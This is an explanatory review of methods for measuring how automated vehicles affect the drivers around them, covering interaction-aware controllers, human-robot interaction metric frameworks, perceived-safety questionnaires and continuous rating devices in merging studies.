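# Human-robot interaction metrics for automated vehicles: perceived safety, subjective ratings, workload and merging success

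## Why a vehicle's effect on other drivers needs measuring

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people perceive and respond to machines that move and act near them. Researchers measure these responses with methods such as questionnaires, continuous reports of how safe a person feels, and counts of how often a task succeeds. An automated vehicle (AV), in which software controls the steering, speed and manoeuvres, is a robot in this sense, and many of the people who encounter it are driving other cars. Researchers can use the same methods to measure how the AV affects those drivers.

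If a car merging from a ramp and a car on the highway are due to reach the same point together, one of them must give way. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied a simplified version of this conflict in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. In a coupled simulator, two or more people drive in the same virtual scene and react to each other. Here, two people sat in one room with a screen between them, and each controlled the speed of a 4.5-metre car on a 150-metre track seen from above. Neither driver had right of way, and every trial began with the cars on a collision course.

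Nine pairs of drivers completed 990 trials in total and crashed in 28. The starting positions and speeds largely determined which car went first. When neither car had an advantage, each went first about equally often, and the pairs typically took longest to get off their collision course.

The other 962 merges were successes by the usual measures, but the order of arrival doesn't show whether the driver who braked was calm or alarmed. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that the place of AVs in ordinary traffic depends largely on whether surrounding drivers accept them. In their merging experiment at Delft, people felt safe less often with an AV than with human drivers, even though the AV did about as well on collisions and merge order.

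### How an interaction-aware controller chooses

An interaction-aware controller is driving software that predicts how nearby people will respond to its actions and uses that prediction to plan. The best-known early example is in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). Earlier planners forecast where other cars would go and kept out of their way, which tended to produce defensive driving that other people found hard to interpret. Sadigh and colleagues started from the observation that an automated vehicle's movements change what the other driver does next.

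*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the full method. The controller needs a model of the human driver, and Sadigh assumes the driver roughly maximises a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the AV. Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that made the recorded driving most probable.

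Planning then has two steps. Write x for the present positions and speeds, a for a candidate plan for the AV, and h for a possible response by the human:

ĥ(a) = the h that maximises R_human(x, a, h)

â = the a that maximises R_AV(x, a, ĥ(a))

The first line predicts the human driver's best response to a given plan. The second scores each plan together with the response it would provoke and picks the plan with the highest score. The AV carries out only the first moment of that plan, then repeats the calculation. This method makes the strong assumption that, over a few seconds, the driver can correctly guess what the AV is about to do and will respond to it without trying to influence the AV in turn.

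An AV's behaviour depends on what its reward contains. When Sadigh added a term that penalised the human's speed, the controller's plan was to merge in front of the human, who would then brake. With other terms, it blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these tactics by hand. But the calculation has no term for how the driver feels about being slowed down or pushed into another lane. An engineer could add one only after finding a way to measure how the driver feels.

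The tests with people had the same gap. Ten participants drove against this controller in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They slowed down, moved left or right, and more often crossed the intersection first when the AV planned for them to do so. In a companion study, eight participants either watched the road or played a phone game while the AV nudged towards them or braked in front of them to detect which they were doing. The main result was how well the AV could distinguish the two states. Sadigh also reports that the AV's reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the human's car or into collisions. All these results concern the cars' movements or the AV's own estimates.

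Scarì and colleagues, reviewing the 2018 journal version of this work, count eight participants and say that the systematic analysis covered only coarse outcomes such as whether the human yielded. That is a little harsh, since the dissertation also includes statistical tests of speed and lane position. But their broader complaint holds, because Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer without including the drivers' own view of it.

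### What the usual tests leave out

Most controllers are never tested with even ten participants. An easy way to test one without participants is to replay recorded traffic around it. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a test of this kind, which compares planned trajectories with the ones human drivers took. Such a test can show whether a planner drives like a person, but not how a person would react to it, because the recorded cars do not respond to the automated vehicle. If the automated vehicle cuts in, the car behind still follows its recorded trajectory.

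Simulated drivers do respond to the AV, but only as their programmer thought a driver would. In one experiment in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), the simulated human "exactly matches the assumptions" of one of the methods under test, including the features in its reward and the way it plans. That method merged in front of the simulated car fastest and scored highest. The paper accurately describes the experiment as a test of performance under correct modelling assumptions, but the result is not evidence about people.

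Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested these assumptions by rebuilding the driver model from Sadigh's controller and comparing it with recordings of real highway traffic. The model predicted the right manoeuvre in 40% of cases. They did not work out how much this would harm any particular controller, and some controllers may tolerate bad predictions. The coupled-simulator experiment also casts doubt on the assumptions. Siebinga and colleagues found that drivers held a steady acceleration and changed it at a few key moments, which someone constantly recalculating the best action would not do.

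Testing with real people is better, but the experiments are usually limited. Many show the road from above, which removes the sense of danger, the feel of motion and the sight of another car approaching through the windscreen. Scarì and colleagues found two lane-changing studies that reported only single trials, and another with 20 participants that described the interaction through a few example cases. One of the most thorough studies they found, by Li and colleagues (2023), asked 24 participants about safety and comfort at intersections and recorded their brain activity, but each person encountered the controller only three times.

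A vehicle's effect on drivers over a few encounters may also differ from its effect in the long run. In the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), drivers repeatedly encountered an AV designed to influence them. The influence worked at first, but with repetition, online participants learned to ignore it, and in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid the AV. The in-person drivers had practised without any AVs until they consistently scored at expert level, so they were probably not just getting used to the simulator.

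Traffic psychologists have the opposite problem. They ask drivers what an encounter was like, but the "AV" in their simulators usually follows a fixed script regardless of what the participant does. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is an exception. In this virtual-reality experiment, drivers met an AV that responded to them in familiar ways, another that always yielded, and a third that never did. They had more positive experiences with the responsive one. A test against replayed traffic could not have produced this finding, which requires both an AV that reacts to drivers and drivers who can say what the encounter was like.

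### Whose experience counts

Three groups of people can judge an AV's driving, and their judgments are not interchangeable. Passengers feel the braking and cornering and have handed over control, so comfort is the obvious thing to ask them about. Streubel, de Beaucorps and Nashashibi (2017) observed in *Evaluation of automated vehicle behavior in intersection scenarios* that satisfying the passenger had been a main concern of research, while much less work had examined how an AV's driving looks from outside.

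Pedestrians see an AV from outside. Most research on how people behave around AVs concerns pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, according to Scarì and colleagues. Crossing the street is perhaps the most studied situation. A pedestrian at the kerb mainly needs to know whether the car will stop, and can usually wait until that is clear.

The driver of a human-driven vehicle (HDV) often can't wait, for example when a merging lane is about to end. This driver is controlling a car at speed, and each time they brake, they change what the AV should do next. They may not know that the other car is automated, and they did not choose to share the road with it. If an AV merges smoothly into a gap but makes the HDV behind it brake, the AV's passenger may be delighted, and asking only the passenger would miss the effect on the HDV driver. TRL, a British transport research organisation, called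 drivers' responses to AVs "relatively under-researched" when it ran a simulator trial on urban roads.

Four kinds of measure cover much of how such an encounter affects the other driver. Perceived safety is how safe the driver feels, which can differ from how likely a crash is. A subjective rating is the driver's judgement of the other vehicle's behaviour, such as how aggressive or predictable it was, given on a scale or in words. Workload is the mental and physical effort of handling the situation. The merging outcome, often reported as merging success, covers who went first, whether the cars collided, and how large the margins were. Scarì and colleagues used one measure of each kind in their experiment, following a four-domain framework from human-robot interaction research.

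### Validity, reliability and study design

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after, and an experiment by Streubel and colleagues shows how a safety measure can lack it. Sixteen drivers went straight over a simulated crossroads where they always had priority, while an AV crossed or joined their path. The researchers measured risk objectively by post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. After each crossing, the drivers also rated the riskiness of the AV's behaviour on a ten-point scale.

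Post-encroachment time is a poor substitute for asking drivers how much risk they felt. Among the crossings where the AV went first, the correlation between this interval and drivers' risk ratings was −0.42. Shorter intervals felt riskier, but differences in the interval account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

However, the interval may not be entirely at fault. Streubel and colleagues suspected that some drivers had misunderstood the risk scale. They also found a considerably stronger correlation, of −0.66, between risk ratings and ratings of how natural the AV's behaviour was. Risky driving may really look unnatural, or the drivers may have formed one general impression and reported it in both ratings.

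A reliable measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it under the same conditions. If a driver meets an identical merge twice and rates its safety 3 the first time and 8 the second, we learn little about the merge from the ratings. Researchers can check reliability only if they repeat a condition. In the intersection study by Li and colleagues, each of the three encounters had a different speed limit, so no participant rated the same condition twice. Repeated ratings can be hard to interpret because drivers learn. If a rating drifts over ten meetings with an AV, it may be unreliable, or it may accurately reflect the driver getting used to the car. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, a stopwatch can time the same merge to the same tenth of a second every time, but it doesn't measure how frightened anyone was.

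How researchers assign people to conditions matters as much as what they ask. In a within-participant design, every driver experiences every condition. Streubel and colleagues had each driver encounter both an aggressive AV, which would cross with half a second to spare, and a passive one, which needed a second and a half. With six traffic scenarios and three starting positions, that came to 36 crossings per driver and 576 in all. This design lets researchers compare a nervous driver's ratings of the aggressive AV with the same driver's ratings of the passive one. Because one encounter can affect ratings of the next, the researchers shuffled the order. The 576 crossings came from only sixteen people, but the main statistical test treated nearly every crossing as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

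In a between-participant design, different groups of drivers get different conditions, which is sometimes the only option. Scarì and colleagues suggest telling one group that there are AVs on the road and leaving another group unaware, to see whether the knowledge itself changes how people judge the AVs. A driver who has been told about the AVs can't then serve in the unaware group. The drawback is that the groups may differ in other ways. With ten drivers in each, two unusually nervous people in one group could produce a difference in perceived safety unrelated to what the drivers were told.

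## Which human-robot interaction metrics transfer to vehicles

Many of the measures that researchers now apply to AVs were first used to study people operating robots, such as a rescuer steering a machine through a collapsed building. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006) wrote *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* to give researchers a shared set of measures for comparing results from different robots. They considered only mobile robots with a task to do, and asked how much effort the human and the robot each had to contribute.

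For the team, they proposed measuring how much of the task gets done, how long it takes and how well the people affected think it went. For example, if a robot is supposed to work alone but a person has to step in 20% of the time, it is 80% effective. They also proposed measuring the operator's workload, situation awareness and understanding of how the machine works. For the robot, they proposed measuring how accurately it monitors itself, how well it tracks people and how long it can work unattended.

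Steinfeld and colleagues cite a list of five roles people can have around a robot (supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander) and note that each needs different information. The driver of a car beside an AV is a bystander. The common metrics from Steinfeld and colleagues offer little for that role beyond the advice to collect ratings from everyone affected, directly or indirectly.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, thought a single score for all missions was unlikely to be found, because success means different things in different missions and usually has several parts. They instead proposed metric classes, each a set of measures of one aspect of a system. The class for human performance, for example, might contain reaction time, decision quality and workload.

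Their experiment shows that a single score can leave out the reasons for a team's performance. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. After eight minutes, any robot still inside was lost, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. The teams of six and eight collected more objects than the smaller teams but also lost more robots. With eight robots, each one spent about half its time waiting for the operator, which the score alone wouldn't have shown.

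Crandall and Cummings also wanted a set of metric classes to predict performance in untested conditions, but they acknowledged that their own set fell short of this goal.

Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, added the rule of thumb that a study should use at least one metric from every class. Reviewing past experiments from their own laboratory, they found that researchers had often collected several correlated metrics but neglected how operators divided their attention. They also criticised Steinfeld's team for leaving trust out of the common operator metrics. The earlier paper lists trust only as a metric for social robots.

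### Four domains and fifteen dimensions

The framework by Scarì and colleagues applies the same idea to AVs. Its four domains work like metric classes:

- **Interaction effect** is how the encounter makes the other driver feel.
- **Interaction perception** is how the driver interprets the AV's behaviour.
- **Interaction effort** is what dealing with the AV costs the driver.
- **Interaction ability** is how well the AV itself performs.

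The domains contain fifteen dimensions, seven of which were already among the common metrics for robots with operators. Another six appear in Gao and Huang (2022), *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, a review of 177 papers on robots that move among people. This literature is closer to road traffic than the work on robots with operators because it involves bystanders, such as a pedestrian passing a delivery robot. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) does not include workload among its eight principles, which include safety, comfort, legibility and politeness.

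A driver beside an AV differs from a robot operator in four ways that affect measurement. The driver is a bystander who gives the AV no instructions. The encounter lasts only seconds, so the driver can't answer a questionnaire during it. The driver may not know that the other car is automated. The two cars also compete for a gap, whereas an operator and a robot succeed or fail together.

Based on these four differences, three of the fifteen dimensions transfer as they are, ten need changes and two do not transfer. This classification comes from reasoning, not from an experiment. Scarì and colleagues present all fifteen as applicable to AVs, but they too found some unsuitable for merging. They left out trust because drivers usually don't know what they are interacting with, and they left out physical safety and spatial comfort because ordinary collision tests already cover them.

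| Dimension (domain) | What it covers | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in technology (effect) | The driver's confidence in automation and attitude towards it | Transfers with changes | The driver has to know that the car is automated |
| Psychological safety (effect) | How safe the driver feels; another name for perceived safety | Transfers | A bystander can feel unsafe without controlling the AV or recognising it as one |
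| Physical safety (effect) | Contact between the robot and a person | Transfers | A collision harms a bystander as much as an operator |
| Spatial comfort (effect) | The space people want around them | Transfers with changes | Distances that suit walking mean little at driving speed |
| Legibility (perception) | How well the driver can infer the AV's goal from its motion | Transfers with changes | A driver has no time to state a prediction mid-merge, so researchers must ask later |
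| Sociability (perception) | How well the AV follows social conventions | Transfers with changes | Questions about a robot's social skills must become questions about road customs, which vary by country |
| Subjective ratings (perception) | The effort a person puts into interacting successfully | Transfers with changes | The driver is not working with the AV, so the rating must name a quality of its driving |
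| Situation awareness (effort) | Noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next | Transfers with changes | A common test freezes the scene to ask questions, which disrupts a merge; eye-tracking does not |
| Workload (effort) | The mental and physical cost of a task | Transfers | Driving is already a task, and another car can make it harder |
| Smoothness (effort) | The shape of the AV's path and how evenly it changes speed | Transfers with changes | A smooth AV may force the other driver to brake, so researchers must measure both cars |
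| Movement similarity (ability) | How closely the AV's motion resembles a human driver's | Transfers with changes | Human merges vary, and small differences in timing decide who goes first |
| Quantitative performance (ability) | The share of tasks completed and the time taken | Transfers with changes | The AV's success may be the other driver's delay, so each needs a separate result |
| Awareness of humans (ability) | How well the AV detects people, predicts their behaviour and adapts to it | Transfers with changes | The driver gives no commands, so the AV must predict the driver's next move |
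| Autonomy (ability) | How well the AV performs without human attention | Does not transfer | The usual measure assumes an operator |
| Self-awareness (ability) | How accurately the AV assesses its own state, limits and faults | Does not transfer | It helps an operator decide when to step in, which a bystander cannot do |

The last two verdicts apply only to measuring the other driver's experience. A manufacturer still has good reason to check that its car can detect a failing sensor, but the driver in the next lane notices the fault only through the car's behavior, such as sudden braking, which other dimensions already cover.

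### Neglect tolerance

Neglect tolerance, the framework's measure of autonomy, describes how a robot's performance declines while its user ignores it. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, developed it because they wanted robots to be "effective servants" that save human attention. Suppose an operator sends a robot towards a target. It makes progress for a while, then reaches an obstacle and stops. Its neglect time, NT, is how long it works before its effectiveness falls below a chosen threshold. If IE is the effort of each interaction, usually approximated by the time it takes, then:

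attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Attention demand is the fraction of the operator's time that one robot uses. Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can handle. In Crandall and Cummings's two-robot maze sessions, an interaction took about 18 seconds and the robot then worked alone for about 22. These times give an attention demand of 0.45 and a fan-out of 2.2. But the teams performed best with four to six robots, so the fan-out estimate can be far off even in the setting it was designed for.

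The attention demand formula is useless for merging. The driver beside the AV never gives it an instruction, so interaction effort (IE) is zero, and so is attention demand. An AV that makes everyone around it brake hard would get the same perfect score as one that merges smoothly. Researchers could count the time the driver spends watching the AV as interaction effort, but they would then be measuring workload, for which there are better measures.

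It is more useful to measure how much the AV relies on the other driver to prevent a crash. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, studied the equivalent problem for robots among pedestrians. They simulated a robot and a person moving straight towards each other from 20 metres apart. In one run the robot ignored the person, who stepped aside, and in another the robot stepped aside while the person kept going. Both runs had the same passing distance, 1.18 metres, and the same minimum time-to-collision (TTC), 3.63 seconds. TTC is the time until two agents would touch if both kept their current speed and course.

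The robot that did not move scored better on the usual measures of smoothness than the robot that moved aside. Its maximum jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was zero, compared with 0.88 for the other robot.

To show who gave way, Wenzel and Probst calculate how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. With d for that distance and r₁ and r₂ for the radii of the two agents, treated as circles, the conflict between them is:

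conflict = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

The level of conflict is 1 when the agents are heading for a direct hit and 0 when they would just miss. At each step, the method compares the conflict with what it would have been if one agent had not changed its velocity. The sum of these differences is that agent's responsibility, or share in resolving the conflict. A robot that kept going while the other moved aside scored 0, and the other scored 1. When both moved aside, each scored 0.5.

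A low share isn't always a fault. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, give the example of a robot overtaking a slow walker from behind. The walker contributes nothing to avoiding the collision, but nobody would expect them to. A highway driver with priority over a merging car may be in a similar position.

The method also assumes that an agent normally continues at constant velocity. A car in a lane that is about to end can't do that, so researchers would need a different baseline for merging. They would also need to test the measure with people, since both papers used only simulated agents.

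### Personal space

Proxemics is the study of how much distance people keep from each other. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones. Gao and Huang list these as intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). Robot researchers often treat entry into personal space as a violation. Hall's subjects were mostly healthy business professionals from the north-eastern United States, so the boundaries may not hold elsewhere, even for people on foot.

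Speed is a bigger problem. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers the 1.2 metres of personal space in one second. A car at 80 km/h, the speed limit in the Delft merging experiment, covers the same distance in about 0.05 seconds. At that speed, a one-second margin is about 22 metres.

The safe distance also depends on direction, which a circle around the driver can't represent. A gap of two metres is ordinary between cars in neighbouring lanes, but driving two metres behind another car at 80 km/h is dangerous.

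The collision index, a common measure of intrusion into a walking person's space, does not work for cars without adjustment. It is highest when the robot and the person are in the same place and falls along a bell curve as they move apart, with a spread of 0.28 metres at the standard setting. When two cars scrape along each other's sides, their centres are about 1.8 metres apart. The index is already close to zero at that distance, so it would miss the collision.

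Some robot safety measures already account for motion, which is part of the change needed for vehicles. Gao and Huang describe a rectangular safety zone that stretches in the direction of travel, and Wenzel and Probst include a measure whose zone grows longer with speed. For cars, this amounts to measuring gaps in seconds, for example with TTC or with time headway, which is the time a following car would take to reach the present position of the car ahead.

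Even then, a time gap doesn't measure comfort, so researchers would still have to ask drivers what gap feels comfortable. In the intersection experiment by Streubel and colleagues, time gaps were a poor guide to how risky drivers found the AV. Scarì and colleagues suggest checking whether people judge the same distance differently when the other car is automated.

### Movement similarity

Researchers often assume that a robot should move like a person. To measure how closely an AV does so, they can record a human driver in a merge, put the AV in the same situation and compare the two paths. Let d(t) be the straight-line distance between the AV's position and the human-driven car's position at time step t, and let T be the last step:

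d(t) = √[(x_AV(t) − x_human(t))² + (y_AV(t) − y_human(t))²]

average displacement error (ADE) = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)] / T

final displacement error (FDE) = d(T)

ADE measures the error between a predicted path and the real one over the whole path, while FDE measures it only at the endpoint. Both are usually in metres and are standard in traffic prediction research. *ReCoG* (2020), which predicts vehicle paths at roundabouts, intersections and highway ramps, points out that many earlier papers reported these errors without an equation, so readers could not tell whether the distances were squared. *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) uses the same two errors and states the formulas.

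Suppose a human merges at a steady 80 km/h, and an AV follows exactly the same path one second later. Its ADE and FDE are both about 22 metres. A second AV matches the human's timing exactly but drives one metre closer to the neighbouring car throughout, so its ADE and FDE are both one metre. By these measures the second AV is far more human-like, although the neighbouring driver might well find it more alarming.

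Dynamic time warping would reverse this result and show almost no difference between the first AV and the human. The method stretches or compresses one path in time to match another, so a robot isn't penalised for being slower than a person. But in a merge, a one-second delay can decide which car goes first, so researchers studying merges should report the difference in timing separately.

An AV's error also depends on which human driver it is compared with. When two drivers are evenly matched, either may go first, as happened in the coupled simulator. An AV that merges behind may therefore have a large error against a driver who merged ahead and a small one against a driver who merged behind. Averaging the human paths is worse, because the average of merging ahead and merging behind could put the car right alongside its neighbour. It is better to compare the AV with the nearest of several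 human merges and report how much those merges differ.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues that simple error measures are often enough for judging predictions where vehicles interact little, such as on highways. That is reasonable for cars following each other in lane, but highway drivers do have to respond to each other when they merge. A small error also doesn't prove that the driving was good, because the human drivers in the coupled simulator sometimes crashed, and an AV could match one of those trajectories perfectly.

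### Weaknesses of the framework

Scarì and colleagues put smoothness under interaction effort, which is supposed to describe the human driver's work, but they define smoothness by the AV's path, speed and acceleration. Gao and Huang more sensibly group it with movement similarity, under how natural a robot's behaviour looks. An AV can drive smoothly by leaving all the braking to someone else, as the stubborn robot did in simulation, so researchers who want to use smoothness to assess effort should also measure the HDV's braking and jerk.

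"Subjective ratings" is a method, while the other dimensions are mostly things to be measured. Perceived-safety questionnaires and NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, both collect subjective ratings. The term has also changed meaning, so two studies could both report subjective ratings but measure different things. Steinfeld and colleagues used it for judgements of how well a human-robot team had done its work. The framework defines it as the effort a person puts into the interaction, which would belong under effort, but places it under perception. In the Delft experiment, the ratings concerned the other driver's intentions and differences between the cars' behaviour.

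The framework also lets its users choose the metrics. Scarì and colleagues say they did not want to create a "checklist", and flexibility makes sense because a roundabout and a highway merge may need different measures. But the four domains have four, three, three and five dimensions, so there are 180 ways to pick one from each, as they did. Two laboratories could both follow the framework without sharing any dimensions.

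Some of those choices would defeat its purpose. A developer could pick collisions for effect, smoothness for effort and success rate for ability, all of which come from vehicle data. Only perception would require asking a driver anything, so the result would be a conventional engineering test with one questionnaire added. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating what they want to measure and choosing the metrics before they see the data. Pina and colleagues offer criteria for the choice, including construct validity and how much information a metric adds to the others.

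Scarì and colleagues have so far applied the framework to one controller in one merging scenario, and they call for tests in lane changes, roundabouts and urban intersections. These tests could show whether an AV's results in a merge predict how drivers will respond to it in other situations. The robot-team metrics fell short at this kind of prediction.

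## Measuring perceived safety by self-report

Perceived safety is one of the few robot measures that transfer to other drivers unchanged, but researchers disagree about what it includes. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers and found the same idea under the names psychological, mental and subjective safety. Many of the papers studied related experiences, such as comfort, trust, stress or surprise. After a merge, a researcher would need a different question for each:

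| Concept | What it refers to | A question for the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | How safe the driver felt | How safe did you feel as the car merged? |
| Perceived risk | How dangerous the driver judged the situation to be | How dangerous was that merge? |
| Comfort | How much at ease the driver was, physically and mentally | How comfortable were you with the gap it left? |
| Trust | Whether the driver expects the car not to harm them | Would you expect this car to leave you enough room next time? |
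| Stress | Whether the demands exceeded what the driver could cope with | Was that more than you could easily handle? |

*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) gives a common definition of perceived safety that combines perceived danger with comfort. The two can differ on the road. If an AV hesitates at the end of a ramp, a driver on the highway may see no danger but still be uneasy about what it will do.

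*Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) uses "perceived risk" and "perceived safety" for the same thing. Perceived safety usually falls as perceived risk rises, but a risk rating judges the situation while a safety rating describes the driver's own state, so a confident driver may rate a merge as dangerous despite having felt safe throughout.

Perceived risk also depends on what would happen if something went wrong. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that drove to a stop sign in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In some runs, a pedestrian crossed the road there. The pedestrian did not significantly affect comfort with the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic one. The car braked identically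 with and without the pedestrian, so a measure based only on its motion would have missed this effect.

### Parts or causes

Trust is the hardest of these concepts to separate from perceived risk. In a simulator experiment (He et al., 2022), 25 people supervised a car that controlled its own speed and steering while other vehicles cut in or braked ahead. After each of 20 events, they rated how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation. Average perceived risk and average trust had a correlation of −0.92 across events, but the correlation within individual participants was weaker, at −0.65. Trust also rose when people met an event for the second time, even after allowing for how critical the event was, while perceived risk showed no such effect. Because trust builds up over several encounters, a rating taken after one merge is a poor measure of it.

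Researchers also disagree about which concept contains the other. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) calls perceived risk an inevitable component of evaluating drivers' trust in automation. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) likewise put perceived risk under trust. They divide psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, with workload under perceived control and surprise under predictability. They call perceived safety a synonym of psychological safety but also argue that it leaves out much of what psychological safety covers, and these two claims are hard to reconcile.

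This broad definition may help a designer look for ways an AV could distress its occupant, which is the case Sirgabsou and colleagues work through. It is less suitable for the driver of another car, because perceived support includes explanations and warnings from the vehicle, and a driver in the next lane gets almost none of these. A study that used this definition and also measured workload and predictability separately would count them twice.

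Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, instead treat comfort, trust, control, familiarity, predictability and context as influences on perceived safety. Their list comes from the literature and three of their own robot studies, so its application to traffic is untested. But separating these influences from perceived safety itself lets researchers test whether more predictable merging makes drivers feel safer. If predictability were part of the safety score, an AV that merged more predictably would score as safer by definition.

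### Questionnaires

The Godspeed questionnaires, introduced by Bartneck and colleagues, measure perceived safety on three scales from 1 to 5, each with a word at either end. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists the word pairs as anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm and quiescent–surprised, and notes that scoring instructions are not readily available.

The obvious score is the average, but a high number means feeling safe on two of the pairs and feeling surprised on the other. Researchers therefore have to reverse the last rating:

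perceived safety = [relaxed + calm + (6 − surprised)] / 3

A driver who is completely relaxed, calm and unsurprised answers 5, 5 and 1 and scores 5. One who is anxious, agitated and surprised answers 1, 1 and 5 and scores 1. Without reversing the third answer, their scores would be 3.67 and 2.33, shrinking the difference from 4 points to 1.33. Rubagotti and colleagues print the middle pair the other way round, as calm–agitated, so readers of a paper that reports only "the Godspeed score" can't be sure what the researchers averaged.

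The surprise item is also a problem in traffic because a driver who expects an AV to push in may be surprised when it yields, which lowers the score even though the driver may feel safer than before. "Quiescent" is also a rare word for participants to interpret between merges. Anxious–relaxed and agitated–calm suit a two-second encounter better, but they describe a general state, which may come from earlier traffic or the simulator itself. A rating taken just before the encounter would help separate these effects.

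The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) has 18 items covering warmth, competence and discomfort. The discomfort items are aggressive, awful, scary, awkward, dangerous and strange. A driver could plausibly call a merging car dangerous, scary or aggressive after watching it for two seconds, and "strange" and "awkward" might suit a car that hesitates. Warmth is difficult to judge through a windscreen. The discomfort items describe the robot rather than the person's feelings, so someone can find a car aggressive and still feel safe because they had already left it plenty of room.

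BEHAVE-II, a set of measures for people's responses to social robots, combines attitude questions with observations of behaviour, such as stepping away. For a driver, the nearest equivalent is braking or steering away. In the experiment by He and colleagues (2022), the seven people who braked in at least one event reported higher risk than the others. But the other 18 never braked, although their risk ratings also varied strongly between events. An HDV driver may also brake out of courtesy, so braking alone is not enough to tell how safe they felt.

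Evidence on the quality of these scales comes mostly from research on robots. Bartneck and colleagues reported indicators of reliability and validity from several earlier studies. The developers of RoSAS suggested that their scale had stronger measurement properties than Godspeed. The HRI Scale Database gives RoSAS 85 out of 100 and Godspeed 23, but these scores rate how well the scales follow guidelines, not how reliable they are. Three of the papers reviewed by Rubagotti and colleagues used Godspeed and three used RoSAS, but none of these papers studied vehicles. Researchers would still need to check the reliability of either scale for merging.

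A single direct question is often more practical. He and colleagues (2022) asked, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?" and participants answered aloud on a ten-point scale. The question is about a specific encounter and takes seconds to answer. However, conflicting answers to several items might reveal that a participant misunderstood a question, which a single answer can't do.

### Rating while it happens

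A rating given after an encounter reduces it to one number. To track how perceived safety changes, researchers give people a device to operate during the drive, such as the steering-wheel buttons in the Delft merging experiment. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) found limited research on such devices in AVs, mostly about passengers' trust and comfort.

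The devices record different physical actions. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a simulator dataset, people pressed a lever harder as they became less comfortable, giving a value from 0 to 100. They rated trust separately after each event or uneventful stretch of road. Van Elburg et al. used a knob that turned from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). He et al. (2022) fixed a pressure sensor to the steering wheel, and a bar of ten lights showed participants how much risk they were reporting. Participants practiced by holding each level for at least three seconds and then matching random numbers given by the experimenter.

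A knob and a pressure sensor produce different errors when people forget to use them. The knob stays at its last setting, so the data keep showing an old rating. The pressure sensor returns to zero, which meant no risk in the experiment by He and colleagues, so a driver too busy to press it would be recorded as feeling safe. This could easily happen in the most frightening merges, when the driver is concentrating on steering and braking.

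He and colleagues found that the sensor added to participants' workload and that participants occasionally forgot to press it. They also mention an on-road experiment in which people missed many events with a similar method. Their participants were only supervising the automation. An HDV driver has less attention to spare, and using the sensor could change the driving that researchers want to study. Researchers can check for this by having some drivers complete the same merges without the sensor and comparing how they drive.

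Ratings also lag behind feelings, because people must notice a feeling, decide how strong it is and move a finger. In the physiological data discussed below, pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before reported risk rose. This is only a rough guide to the reaction delay, since the risk curve in that comparison was an estimate. Still, a 0.4-second delay would take up a fifth of a two-second merge. If researchers match each rating to the cars' positions at the same instant, they may attribute it to the wrong part of the manoeuvre.

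Delays also vary between people. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded two participants from their experiment who adjusted the knob only at the end of a run, long after the critical moment, or not at all. They also excluded a first round of ratings from someone who had misunderstood the knob, and a participant with unusual scores who considered it normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. The last exclusion is harder to justify, because this person may have used the knob correctly to report an uncommon opinion.

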